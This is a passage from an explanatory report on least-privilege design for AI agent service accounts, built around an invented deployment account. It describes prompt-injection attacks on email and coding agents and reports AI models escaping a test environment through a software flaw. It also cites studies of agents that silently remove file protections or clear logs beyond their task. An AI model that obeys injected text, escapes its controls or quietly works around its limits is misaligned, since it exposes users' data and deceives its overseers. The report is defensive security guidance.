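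In Meta's example, an agent that manages someone's email receives a spam message. The message contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the spammer. The attack fails if the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, if it has no access to private data, or if a person checks each draft before the agent sends it.

A similar attack has worked on a coding agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report of an instruction in a public code repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent didn't need root or other administrator rights. Its token gave it access to every repository the user could reach, although a request to summarize the issues in one repository needed only two read-only tools.

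shop-deploy has all three of Meta's properties, partly because of its job and partly because of permissions 2, 5 and 6.

| | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive systems or private data | Changes state or communicates externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job itself | Release notes and log output | The production server | Installs releases and restarts the service |
| 2. Home directories | Files written by other people and programs | Credentials and personal files | Can change those files |
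| 5. Hosting token | | The company's hosting account | Can change or delete what the account contains |
| 6. Outbound network access | Pages from any address | | Can send data to any address |

Removing permissions 2 and 5 would take away the account's access to the most valuable data and its power to delete servers. Restricting permission 6 to the few addresses the job needs would block most outbound connections. The administrator also has to close off the ways to gain root access, since root could bypass these limits.

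The narrowed account would still have all three properties, because a deployment agent reads text from elsewhere and changes a production server. For a comparable coding agent that works on production systems, Meta recommends filtering what the agent reads by author. shop-deploy's agent could read only release notes by the shop's own developers, but the application's logs may contain text that customers typed. If the agent has to read those logs, a person should approve the installation. This safeguard is imperfect because, as Meta notes, people sometimes confirm a warning without reading it.

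Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. For example, filtering untrustworthy inputs would probably not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because no injected text is known to have caused it.

### Permissions that other agents hold

A closure for one account can also be incomplete because other agents act on what the account writes. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege misses two features of multi-agent systems, which he calls gatekeeping and composition. Gatekeeping means that an agent without access to some data may still approve someone else's access to it. Composition means that what an agent can bring about depends partly on the actions of other agents it can influence.

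Suppose the shop adds a second agent that decides on requests for temporary access to the customer database. This agent can't open the database itself, so a review of its file permissions would find nothing alarming. But if it reads shop-deploy's deployment reports before deciding, what shop-deploy writes in them can influence who gets access.

Parisel represents this with a graph in which an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. If two agents can communicate directly, arrows run both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks can send back text that influences the sender. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. In a closure, this adds the rule that whoever can write what an agent reads can also do what that agent can do. This is a worst-case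 rule, since the other agent may ignore the text.

The graph can reveal dangerous arrangements even when every agent has modest permissions. An agent that requests access may be able to influence the agent that approves the request, which Parisel calls decision manipulation. An agent that approves access may also influence how the other agent uses it. Parisel also looks for chains that connect areas the organization meant to keep separate, such as finance and production.

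Some connections matter more than others, so Parisel includes an arrow only if it passes a threshold based on how far apart the agents' resources are in the organization. If D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, their distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. Before that multiplication, resources that share only the top level have a distance of 1/2, and each further level they share divides it by four. In Parisel's example, a finance resource and an engineering resource are 1/8 × 1.75, or about 0.22, apart, which is also the threshold.

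This measure suits a large company better than a single server. Resources on web1 would be close together, so a high threshold could hide every connection between the agents that use them. Parisel acknowledges a further weakness, which is that two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. For web1, the administrator can set the threshold to zero, which keeps every arrow.

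The administrator can then remove the arrows that nobody needs. shop-deploy could report only a version number and a result from a fixed list, which would leave little room for text that another agent might follow as an instruction. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that a person who approves an agent's request see facts from the system that issues permissions rather than the agent's own explanation. The same precaution makes sense when another agent approves the request.

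### Missing rules, software flaws and blocked work

A closure includes only the routes that its rules cover. Baldwin's tool found every Unix configuration problem published at the time, but this shows only that it could find known routes. If nobody remembers that an old script on web1 contains a cloud token, the reviewer will have no rule for it, and the closure will be too small. Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar gap in agent systems, where a tool may keep a credential that the permission system never issued. If a closure does not include root, the reviewer can conclude only that no known route leads there.

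The method can also list things that will never happen. It ignores time, so it counts the route through an administrator's home directory even if the administrator logs in once a year. This does little harm when the job doesn't need the permission, since it should be removed anyway. If the job does need the permission, the reviewer should check whether the route works before redesigning the job to do without it.

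This method cannot find routes that depend on unknown software flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a restricted environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, quoted by IT-Online, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program meant to limit their downloads. A reviewer who had computed the closure beforehand would have found no way through that program.

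Blank argues in the same article that permissions still determined where the models could go and what they could do there. A reviewer can prepare for this by adding a hypothetical rule and recomputing the closure. For web1, the rule might be that an outsider can run commands as the application's user. If the new closure includes the customer database but not root or the backup server, the other limits would contain at least part of the damage.

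Forbidding a combination can also block legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues treat the three properties in Meta's rule as "sticky", so a session keeps a property even after the agent loses the permission that introduced it. This is sensible because withdrawing read access doesn't remove a private file's text from the agent's context. But an agent that has read both private code and untrusted text can no longer publish anything in that session, even if its user wants it to move some of the private code to a public repository. Starting a new session doesn't help if the task brings the same properties back. The owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted process has to clean the material and pass it to a separate session.

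shop-deploy's agent could face this problem after a failed deployment, if it needs both a log with customers' details and help from an outside website. One session could read the log without network access and produce only a standard error code, which a second session could look up. A ban on the combination also depends on correct labels. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a tool wrongly labelled as having no external channel would let the forbidden combination through.

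A closure can sometimes show that a blanket ban is unnecessary. Baldwin's example is the common rule that only root may write to /etc, the directory for system settings. The rule prevents a trusted group from doing maintenance there, because administrators cannot quickly check whether a member's mistake would let everyone else in. If administrators compute what other users can obtain, they can let the group do the work and detect such a mistake.

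## Why do permissions accumulate on these accounts?

Permission creep, the growth of an account's permissions beyond what its job needs, can happen even when administrators are careful. Parkinson and colleagues warn that "individually reasonable additions can accumulate" until an account has far more access than it should. Most of the causes are ordinary parts of setting up and repairing servers.

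### Missing permissions cause errors, and surplus ones don't

If shop-deploy lacks a permission it needs, the deployment fails, and somebody has to fix the problem before the release can go out. Unneeded permissions don't make deployments fail. Saltzer and Schroeder saw an advantage in starting with no permissions, because wrongful refusals are discovered quickly. As a side effect, administrators regularly get reasons to add permissions but hardly any to remove them.

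Netwrix's *Creating a Least Privilege Service Account for Linux Resources* shows how a service account can accumulate permissions. Netwrix sells software that controls administrators' access to servers, and the software needs its own account on each one. The instructions start with a sudo rule that lets this account run about 30 programs without a password. If the software then can't open a session, the administrator searches the server's logs for the command that sudo refused, adds it to the rule and tries again. The instructions include no step for removing commands from the rule.

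Netwrix attributes another error to the account being missing from the sudo policy, and the sample fix is a rule that allows every command without a password. An administrator who adds this rule removes the restriction, even if the narrow rule stays in place.

Removing a permission is also riskier for the person who does it. If the removal makes the next deployment fail, everyone knows who caused it, but nobody finds out if it prevents an accident. It is hard to be sure that an account will never need a permission, because some tasks, such as restoring a backup, may come up only once a year.

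### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Setting up a server requires more permissions than running it, because installing packages and writing the service's definition require root. If the agent does the set-up, its account needs the extra permissions for perhaps an afternoon. But set-up often has no formal end, so there is no obvious time to revoke them.

Permissions also accumulate through pilot projects. A team testing what an agent can do may give it wide access, which is fairly safe on a test server that holds nothing valuable. If the trial goes well, the quickest way to start real use is to keep the configuration that worked. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller of 1Password, which sells password and credential management, describes the usual order of events as "deployment first, governance retrofit, incident, actual policy".

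Reviewing permissions at the start isn't enough if nobody repeats the review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with security agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, illustrates this with a hypothetical organization that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, the organization gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, which gives the attacker the agent's access and the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs appear to show a trusted agent doing its job.

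The agent's permissions in this example were too broad on the first day, and they became more dangerous as other systems came to depend on the agent, even if none were added. A reviewer who only compared the current settings with the original ones could have missed the added danger.

A broad permission can also expand without anyone editing it. shop-deploy's access to every home directory will include the home of the next developer to join, and its hosting token will cover the company's next project. The same happens in large cloud services. Providers add permissions as they release products, and an administrator role that covers everything normally includes the new ones. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* counted 51,000.

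Finally, the person who knows why an account has a permission may leave. A successor who finds an unexplained permission on a working account has little reason to remove it. One network administrator told 1Password that an outage took a long time to trace because an agent had been using an expired credential and the company had almost no records for its non-human accounts. Responsibility for agents is often unclear even before anyone leaves. When 1Password asked who is accountable if an agent causes harm, answers varied widely, and 5% of respondents named the agent itself.

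### Borrowed access and saved approvals

An agent that works under a person's login starts with every permission that person has accumulated, possibly over many years. Michael Scott, head of security at the data-security company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that the first thing he checks is whether an agent has its own identity or uses its user's permissions. An agent that uses its user's permissions could have modest access when a trainee starts it and control of the production database when a senior engineer does.

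Permissions also accumulate through coding agents, which often ask for approval before running a command and let the user save the answer as a rule. Users accept 93% of these prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or the period for either figure.

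Anthropic thinks most of the commands are probably harmless, which could explain a high approval rate. But when it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the usual prompts, only 13.6% refused it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic published these figures while promoting an automatic replacement for the prompts, which gave it a reason to emphasize how badly people review prompts.

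When a user saves a rule to approve one command, the rule stays in force afterwards. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow any shell command. A more common type allows any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. Someone who saves such a rule to run one Python script also approves every Python script the agent writes later.

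These rules remove a check on how the agent uses the account's permissions, but they don't expand those permissions on the server. Like surplus permissions, the rules cause no errors that would prompt anyone to delete them.

### Vendors' defaults

Some accounts have broad access from the start because the vendor's instructions call for it. Red Hat's *Improve the security of nodes managed by Ansible Automation Platform* concerns Ansible, a tool that logs in to servers to run automation jobs. Red Hat recommends a dedicated account on each server with this rule:

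`ansible ALL=(ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL`

Like shop-deploy's rule, Red Hat's gives the account full control of the machine. Red Hat explains that the account must be able to run "any current or future automation job", so its permissions have to cover jobs that nobody has planned yet. Red Hat does limit who can use the account, which accepts only SSH keys and only connections from Ansible's own machines. These limits help keep outsiders from using it, but they don't restrict what a faulty job can do if it comes from one of those machines.

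The rule is understandable for a tool that may have to manage anything on a server, but it is a poor model for an account with one job. An administrator in a hurry may still copy it because it always works and comes from a reputable vendor's security guide. Red Hat also suggests that several teams can share the account, each with its own key. A shared account needs enough access for all of the teams' jobs, so every team gets permissions that only the others need.

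Netwrix aims for narrower access than root, warning that using root would be "a drastic over-provisioning of privileges". But the account in its instructions is equivalent to root even before any troubleshooting, because the programs in the initial rule can change passwords, create users, write files and edit the sudo policy, and the rule doesn't restrict their arguments. Software that manages administrators' accounts may need this much power, but someone who trusted the words "least privilege" in the title would underestimate it.

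StepSecurity notes that GitHub's hosted machines also run jobs with passwordless sudo. Scripts can come to depend on it. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) gives a sample workflow (a file that tells GitHub which automated jobs to run) whose build and test scripts both run through sudo. If a team moved such a workflow to its own permanent server, the scripts would fail until someone rewrote them or granted sudo, and granting sudo is quicker.

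### How common surplus permissions are

Koishybayev and colleagues studied 447,238 workflows from 213,854 code repositories and classified 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged. They found the repositories by searching a public archive of GitHub activity for events that GitHub's automation account created between 2019 and July 2021.

GitHub gave workflows write access to the repository by default, and a developer could reduce this by adding a permissions field to the workflow file. Only about 900 files, or 0.2%, had the field. The researchers counted all the others as over-privileged without checking what access each workflow needed. Some of those workflows must have needed write access, because the search favored repositories in which automation had changed something. The figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely developers change a default than of how many workflows had too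 much access.

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permissions field in 71.2% of the workflows it examined. This suggests some improvement, though the two samples differ. The most dangerous mistakes it looked for were rare, and most faults were omissions, which fits the idea that surplus access often comes from settings nobody changed.

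Microsoft's 2023 report, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments, found that cloud identities (the accounts of people and programs) used only 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft's 2024 report put the figure at 2%, and Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* cites a 2022 figure of 5.3% from the security company Permiso.

These percentages are so low partly because cloud roles can be very broad. More than half of the identities in Microsoft's 2023 report had access to everything, including services their organizations may never have used. An administrator could work all year and still use a tiny fraction of such a role's permissions. The count also gives permission to list files the same weight as permission to delete a database. Microsoft was selling a product that finds unused permissions, and its report doesn't explain how it calculated the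 average.

In the same report, more than 80% of the identities that belonged to programs had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. A few may have existed for emergencies or yearly tasks, but many were probably forgotten accounts left over from finished work.

Parkinson and colleagues cite the 99.8% and 1% figures to show that least privilege is rare in practice, and Anthropic's 93% to show that users tend to approve whatever lets the work continue. The figures support both points well, but none of them comes from deployment accounts on servers or from tracking an account over time, so they don't show how quickly an account's permissions grow.

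In late May and early June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms about AI agents. Among the developers, 40% said they let agents keep access to systems and secrets after a task ended. At about four in ten organizations, agents could reach data beyond what anyone had approved. A third of the developers who used agents reported a breach or security incident at their company tied to a non-human identity with excessive permissions. Non-human identities can include ordinary scripts as well as agents.

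These answers are self-reports, and 1Password is building a product to control agents' credentials. Respondents may also have interpreted "approval" differently. The survey is reasonable evidence that many firms know they have this problem, but its percentages are only rough estimates of how many do.

### Is permission creep different for agents?

Scott considers permission creep in agents a different problem from permission creep in employees. Employees usually accumulate access gradually, as they change roles or join temporary projects, and security teams can recognize this even if they don't always fix it. An agent may act for several employees with different permissions, or start another agent to do part of the work. Both lead to access decisions that nobody anticipated when deploying the first agent.

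Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, a network security company, describes more familiar causes. Agents take on the access of systems they connect to, developers link them to new tools to solve immediate problems, and broad access is faster to configure than narrow access. The Five Eyes agencies partly agree with both views, writing that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and belong in existing security frameworks, but that controls designed for people don't always work well for agents.

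Permissions seem to accumulate on agents' accounts for mostly the same reasons as on other accounts, especially those used by scripts rather than employees. Like an agent, a script never changes jobs or resigns, so no such event prompts a review of its account. Baldwin found similar problems on MIT's computers in 1987, when people loosened permissions to share information with colleagues. Permissions may accumulate faster on agents' accounts because agents attempt more varied work and are refused access more often, but none of these sources measures the rate. Scott's point about delegation is stronger for a general assistant that serves many people than for an account with one job.

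Agents differ from scripts mainly in what they do with surplus permissions. An agent may use them to get around an obstacle or to run a more powerful tool than it needs, which makes the surplus harder to find. A reviewer who removes whatever an account hasn't used for 90 days will catch most of a script's leftover permissions. But if an agent has used the docker group as a shortcut even once during that time, its membership will look necessary.

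### How shop-deploy acquired its six permissions

The following history is invented, like the account itself.

| Date | What happened | Permission gained | When the need ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | An administrator creates shop-deploy on web1 for a two-week trial. The server's firewall has never limited outgoing connections. | 6. Unrestricted outbound network access | The job never needed more than a few addresses |
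| 7 October 2025 | The agent sets up the application but can't install system packages. The administrator copies a sudo rule from an automation tool's guide. | 1. Passwordless sudo for all commands | Two days later, when the set-up was complete |
| 8 October 2025 | The administrator unpacks the runner in the account's home. Its working directories disappear at every restart, so she adds a script that root runs to recreate them. | 3. Ownership of the runner's files | The runner needs the script, but the account never had to own it |
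| 19 January 2026 | An urgent release needs a settings file from the home of a developer on holiday, and the file needs a correction. To avoid another delay like this, the administrator opens every home to the account. | 2. Read and write access to every home directory | The next week, when the developer moved the file to /srv/shop |
| 16 March 2026 | The team tries running the shop in containers. | 4. Membership of the docker group | 10 April, when the team gave up the idea |
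| 5 June 2026 | The server's disk fills up during a sale. A developer creates a token so that the agent can order more storage, and chooses the first type on the list. | 5. A hosting API token with full account scope | The same afternoon |

The trial never formally ended. By November 2025 the agent was installing every release, and the administrator meant to tidy up the account after the Christmas sales.

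By January, the account could already use sudo to open any home directory, and in March it could have used sudo to control Docker. But the agent's file-reading tool and the container scripts didn't use sudo, so they failed with "Permission denied". Each time, the administrator granted the permission that would clear the error without checking what the account could already do, so shop-deploy ended up with several separate routes to root.

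She left the company in August 2026. Her successor took over an account that had worked for ten months, with no written record of what it was for. He couldn't tell which permissions the next release would need, so he left them all in place.

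## How is a stated job turned into a narrow account?

The new administrator of web1 needs a job statement before he can judge shop-deploy's permissions. He should write it without looking at the current permissions, since it is easy to think of a reason for each one. The statement below is invented, like the account. It assumes that the runner has moved to a separate machine, runner1, and that the agent connects to web1 from there.

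### The job statement

| Part | shop-deploy on web1 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Install tagged releases of the shop, restart it, check its health and report the result. Return to the previous release if the check fails. |
| Owner | The shop's lead developer. The administrator of web1 is the deputy. |
| Inputs | A developer's ticket that names one release, the signed release itself, and its release notes. |
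| May read | Files in /srv/shop, the application's health page and its start-up log. |
| May change | Files in /srv/shop. |
| May restart | shop.service, at most three times an hour. |
| May connect to | The release store, and the health page on web1 itself. |
| Must never | Install an unsigned release or one that no ticket names. Change the database's structure or delete customers' data. Open other users' home directories. Change its own permissions, login keys, runner or logs. Manage the hosting account. |
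| When refused | Stop, keep the last working release running, and report the refused action to the owner. Do not look for another route. |
| Expires | Noon on Tuesday 12 January 2027, unless the owner renews it. |

According to *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, a request for automated SSH access should name the command the process will run, the application it serves, the person responsible, and the accounts and machines it will connect from. An approver can compare these details with the job, which isn't possible if the request only asks for "access for the deployment agent".

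The ticket links each deployment to a person. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

The expiry date forces a review. When the statement expires, the next deployment fails and someone has to decide whether the shop still needs the account. The date falls after the Christmas sales, at noon on a working day, so a forgotten renewal does little harm.

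The job also may not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organizations to consider other, possibly lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks. A script could install the release and restart the shop. The agent is useful for noticing special steps in the release notes, working out why a release won't start, and explaining the problem to a developer. If releases rarely need any of this, a script is the better choice.

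### Deriving the permissions

For each action in the statement, the administrator identifies the resource involved and the smallest permission that allows the action. The administrator then grants the account only those permissions.

| Action | Resource | Smallest permission | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | The account on web1 | One SSH key that starts one program | The key works from runner1 and fails from a laptop |
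| Download the release | The release store | A token that can read one release for 30 minutes | The token fetches that release but can't fetch another or upload anything |
| Install a release or return to the previous one | /srv/shop | Ownership of that directory | The release appears there, and writing to /etc fails |
| Restart the application | shop.service | The one-line sudo rule given earlier | The restart works, and stopping the service fails |
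| Check its health | The health page | A connection to one local port | The page loads, and a connection to the database fails |
| Find out why it won't start | The start-up log | Read access through a group | The log opens, and editing it fails |
| Report the result | The ticket | None on web1, because the runner sends the report | A connection from web1 to the ticket system fails |

None of these actions requires access to other people's home directories, membership in the docker group, the hosting token, or ownership of any part of the account's runner. The account keeps only two of its six current permissions, sudo and network access, and both are much more limited.

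The smallest available permission sometimes still allows more than the job needs. The owner of /srv/shop can delete old releases as well as add new ones, because ordinary file permissions don't separate the two. This matters little here, since the release store keeps its own copies.

### Logging in through one program

The SSH server's list of accepted keys can attach restrictions to each key. The agent's entry would look like this, with the key itself shortened:

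`restrict,from="192.0.2.20",command="/usr/local/bin/shop-gate",expiry-time="202701121200" ssh-ed25519 AAAA...`

The manual page OpenBSD's *sshd* explains the options.

| Option | Effect on shop-deploy |
|---|---|
| `restrict` | Disables the forwarding of connections, interactive terminals and the account's own login script, plus whatever future versions add to this set |
| `from` | Accepts the key only from runner1's address |
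| `command` | Runs shop-gate, whatever command the agent asks for |
| `expiry-time` | Rejects the key after noon on 12 January 2027 |

The `command` option does not stop the agent from forwarding network connections through web1 to other machines, so the entry also needs `restrict`. The `from` option makes a stolen key harder to use elsewhere, but it does not protect against someone who controls runner1.

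NIST recommends command and source restrictions for all automated keys unless someone approves an exception. It also strongly recommends keeping the list of accepted keys where only root can change it, and configuring the server to look for keys only there. Otherwise shop-deploy could give itself a second, unrestricted key. NIST advises against accounts that both accept SSH keys and hold private keys for other servers, because an intruder could use them to move from one machine to the next. shop-deploy therefore keeps no private keys on web1.

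The program shop-gate is part of the invented example. Root owns it, but it runs as shop-deploy. The SSH server passes it the agent's original request in an environment variable, and it accepts only five:

- install a release, identified by its number
- return to the previous release
- restart the shop
- check the shop's health
- show the start-up log

It must compare the request with this list as plain text and never pass the request to a shell, which might run extra commands hidden in it.

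In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on Google's practice, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues compare a forced command with an ordinary SSH login, using the example of a program that distributes a configuration file to web servers. If the program logs in normally as the web server's user, it can also stop the server permanently, replace it with another program or read its data. A bug could take down every server at once. If the login instead runs a forced command that receives the file, checks it and restarts the server, the program can do nothing else. They rate this method as simple and easy to audit, but hard to extend to many different actions. Five requests should be manageable, and a log entry such as "install 4.12.0" describes the whole action.

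The agent can no longer improvise on web1, so it has to stop if a release needs an unexpected step, although it can still experiment on a test server. The permissions behind shop-gate should be narrow too, because small programs like it can have flaws, as Buildkite found with its script for repairing file ownership.

### Files, network and credentials

The application runs as its own ordinary user, here called shop. The files are divided so that shop-deploy can write only to the releases.

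| Location | Owner | Other accounts with access | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| /srv/shop | shop-deploy | All accounts can read it | Releases, which contain no secrets |
| /etc/shop | root | shop can read it | Settings, including the database password |
| /var/lib/shop | shop | None | Files that customers upload |
| /var/log/shop-startup | shop | shop-deploy can read it | Messages from the application's start-up |

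The settings file that a developer moved to /srv/shop in January has to move again, to /etc/shop, because shop-deploy owns /srv/shop and could replace any file in it. The start-up log is separate from the main log so that the agent doesn't read text that customers typed. Checkmk arranges its monitoring program similarly. Root owns the installed files that don't change, and the program's account gets access to what it needs through a group.

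The code that shop-deploy installs can still read the database password, so shop-gate checks each release's signature before installing it. The build system signs releases with a private key stored nowhere else, and root owns the public key on web1. Barrett and colleagues recommend signing configuration files independently of the program that distributes them, so that someone who takes over that program can't send out a malicious file.

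The firewall on web1 can match outgoing connections to the account that opened them. It lets shop-deploy reach only the release store and the health page's port. Runner1 needs its own list of allowed destinations, with web1, the ticket system and the model provider on it. The shop user needs a list too, because newly installed code could otherwise connect to addresses that shop-deploy can't.

The account's only other credential is the download token. When a developer approves a ticket, the ticket system issues a token that can read the release named in the ticket and expires after 30 minutes. The runner passes the token to shop-gate with the request. The token therefore also enforces the rule against installing a release not named in any ticket, which file permissions could not do.

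The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing long-lived secrets with this kind of credential, limited to the exact resources, operations and time needed. The short lifetime mainly protects against the misuse of copies left in logs, backups and session records, and much less against a mistake during the job. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token with the same powers and a 30-minute lifetime would still have allowed it. An administrator who can make only one improvement should reduce what the credential can do rather than shorten its lifetime.

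Very short token lifetimes also cause failures, for example when a token expires during a slow download. The system that issues the tokens needs its own credential, which usually lasts much longer and must stay out of the agent's reach. Here the ticket system holds that credential.

### Dividing work among accounts

The Five Eyes agencies advise organizations to give each agent a separate identity with its own keys and to keep a register of approved agents. Organizations should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running and refuse access to any that aren't listed. If two agents shared shop-deploy, the administrator couldn't suspend one without stopping the other, and the logs wouldn't show which had restarted the shop. An agent that does two jobs also needs two accounts, or each job will run with the permissions of both.

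Building and deploying are a good example of jobs to separate. A build downloads packages from many places and runs code from them, so it needs broad network access but no access to production. A deployment needs access to production but almost no other network access. An account that did both could download hostile code and deploy it directly to the live shop. Even with separate accounts, a hostile package can still affect the release, because the build system signs whatever it builds. Package review and release testing have to address that risk.

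NIST advises against SSH keys that give development or test systems access to production. The test server therefore has its own deployment account, with a different key and tokens that don't work in production. Barrett and colleagues recommend the same separation so that a mistake in a test can't overwrite live data. Separate accounts would have prevented the PocketOS deletion only if someone had also kept the token that worked in production out of staging.

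Another account or a person should carry out destructive actions. On web1, a database administrator applies changes to the database's structure after making a backup. The agent can read the release notes and record in the ticket that a release needs such a change. Some releases will therefore have to wait for the administrator. The delay is minor for a shop that makes a few such changes a year, but a team that makes them every day would probably want a separate account that can apply reviewed changes.

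The Five Eyes agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples are system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. One of their scenarios shows why the decision can't depend on the agent's judgment. An organization gives an agent write access to most of the file system so that it can install security patches. Someone without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. If its account could only install patches, it could not have changed the logs.

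### Testing the refusals

Barrett and colleagues recommend testing that a role has enough permissions for its work "but no more". The tester lists actions to attempt and the expected result of each, then runs them, ideally before a permissions change reaches production. The last column of the permissions table is a short version of such a list.

An action can fail for reasons other than permissions. If the release store is offline, for example, an upload will fail even if the token allows uploads. The tester should therefore try the same action from an account with permission to do it. If that attempt succeeds and shop-deploy's fails, the permissions are probably the cause.

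Each forbidden action needs two tests, one through shop-gate to check the program and one in a shell that the administrator opens as shop-deploy to check the account behind it. For example, if shop-deploy still belongs to a group that can read every home directory, only the shell test would reveal it, because shop-gate has no request for reading other files.

Tests of forbidden actions should do no damage if the actions succeed. On web1, the tester can try to read a harmless marker file in a home directory. Attempts to stop services or delete data belong on the test server, which has the same configuration.

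Jobs that appear to succeed need checking too, since a missing permission doesn't always cause an error. Checkmk warns that its monitoring program may leave out data if it runs under an ordinary account without the necessary permissions. A deployment account could have the same problem if its health check skips whatever it can't read and reports that all is well. The developers can test for this by putting a deliberately broken release on the test server and checking whether the agent notices, rolls back and reports the failure.

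The agent's own behavior is also worth testing, for example by giving it a ticket that requires a forbidden step and checking whether it stops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get around its safeguards. The tester should repeat the ticket test when the model changes, because a new model may respond differently under the same permissions.

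### Low-risk tasks and gradual deployment

The joint guidance appeared on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the Five Eyes countries' first guidance specifically on AI agents. The agencies recommend separate identities, short-lived credentials, the minimum privileges for each task, explicit "do-not-do" rules, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges. They say an agent should start with little access and independence and receive more only as evaluations justify it. If it fails, the organization should take back some of that access. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop by default and refer the matter to a person.

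Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether shop-deploy's job qualifies is doubtful, because a faulty release can stop sales and the application handles customers' data. Read strictly, the advice would keep the agent out of production.

The agencies also suggest classifying each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed. Installing a signed release is fairly safe if shop-gate can restore the previous one within a minute. Changing the database may be impossible to undo, so a person still does it. Narrowing the account makes the agent's task less risky, but the production shop is still important.

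A cautious plan would let the agent deploy only to the test server for the first month. It would then prepare production deployments, with a developer approving each one. If that goes well, it might install minor releases unattended during office hours. Each stage should have a stated condition for going back, such as any attempt by the agent to get around a refusal.

The guidance is expert advice illustrated with hypothetical scenarios, and it doesn't measure how much each recommendation reduces risk. The agencies write that methods for evaluating agents' security are still developing. Some of their proposals, such as having several agents approve an action or requiring cryptographic proof that an agent's code is unmodified, would cost a small organization more than they are likely to save. Separate accounts, minimal permissions and a way to undo changes are cheap, and were good practice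 long before AI agents.

### When a narrow account gets in the agent's way

A narrow account will sometimes block something the agent legitimately needs. The work may then stall, or the agent may look for a workaround that is worse than the permission it was denied.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives some evidence for the second concern. It describes coding agents that came across a read-only file, which the project's instructions also listed as protected. One agent removed the protection, made its edit and never mentioned doing so. Another tried five ways around the protection, changed nothing in the end and told the user about it. A third only looked at the file's permissions, offered to prepare the change for someone with write access, and stopped. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each response is.

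In the first case the agent could remove the protection, presumably because its account owned the file. The same attempt would fail on web1 for the files in /etc/shop, because root owns them. Since an agent may try workarounds, its account shouldn't be able to change its own limits, but that danger is a poor reason to grant more access. An agent that keeps trying can still waste time or cause side effects within /srv/shop, and it may find a route that the administrator missed.

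A clear refusal may reduce such attempts. Instead of "Permission denied", shop-gate can return a message such as "shop-deploy is not allowed to change the database. This is intentional. Add the request to the ticket and stop."

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a similar test in which researchers asked agents to check a server's free disk space. The task was harmless and the login worked, but a notice displayed at login told agents not to proceed. In some trials, the agent's instructions stated that the owner had authorized the check. Claude Code agents weighed this claim against the notice, judged the notice more authoritative and stopped. A written notice can evidently influence some agents, but a badly worded one could stop work the owner wants done.

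Others think explaining refusals is a mistake. *KAIJU* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tools, argues that a model that learns why a command failed can rephrase it, try another tool or probe for the limits of the policy. A blocked action therefore returns only a generic error. Barrett and colleagues take a middle position. They would give no explanation to callers with few privileges, but would give more trusted callers a reference code to take to the security team or use to request temporary access.

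The better approach depends on how the limit works. If a filter blocks commands that match a certain pattern, revealing the pattern makes the filter easier to avoid. The kernel's file permissions still work when an agent knows exactly which directory is closed. For shop-deploy, it therefore seems best to say that the limit is deliberate and whom to ask about it, but to leave out the details of any filter.

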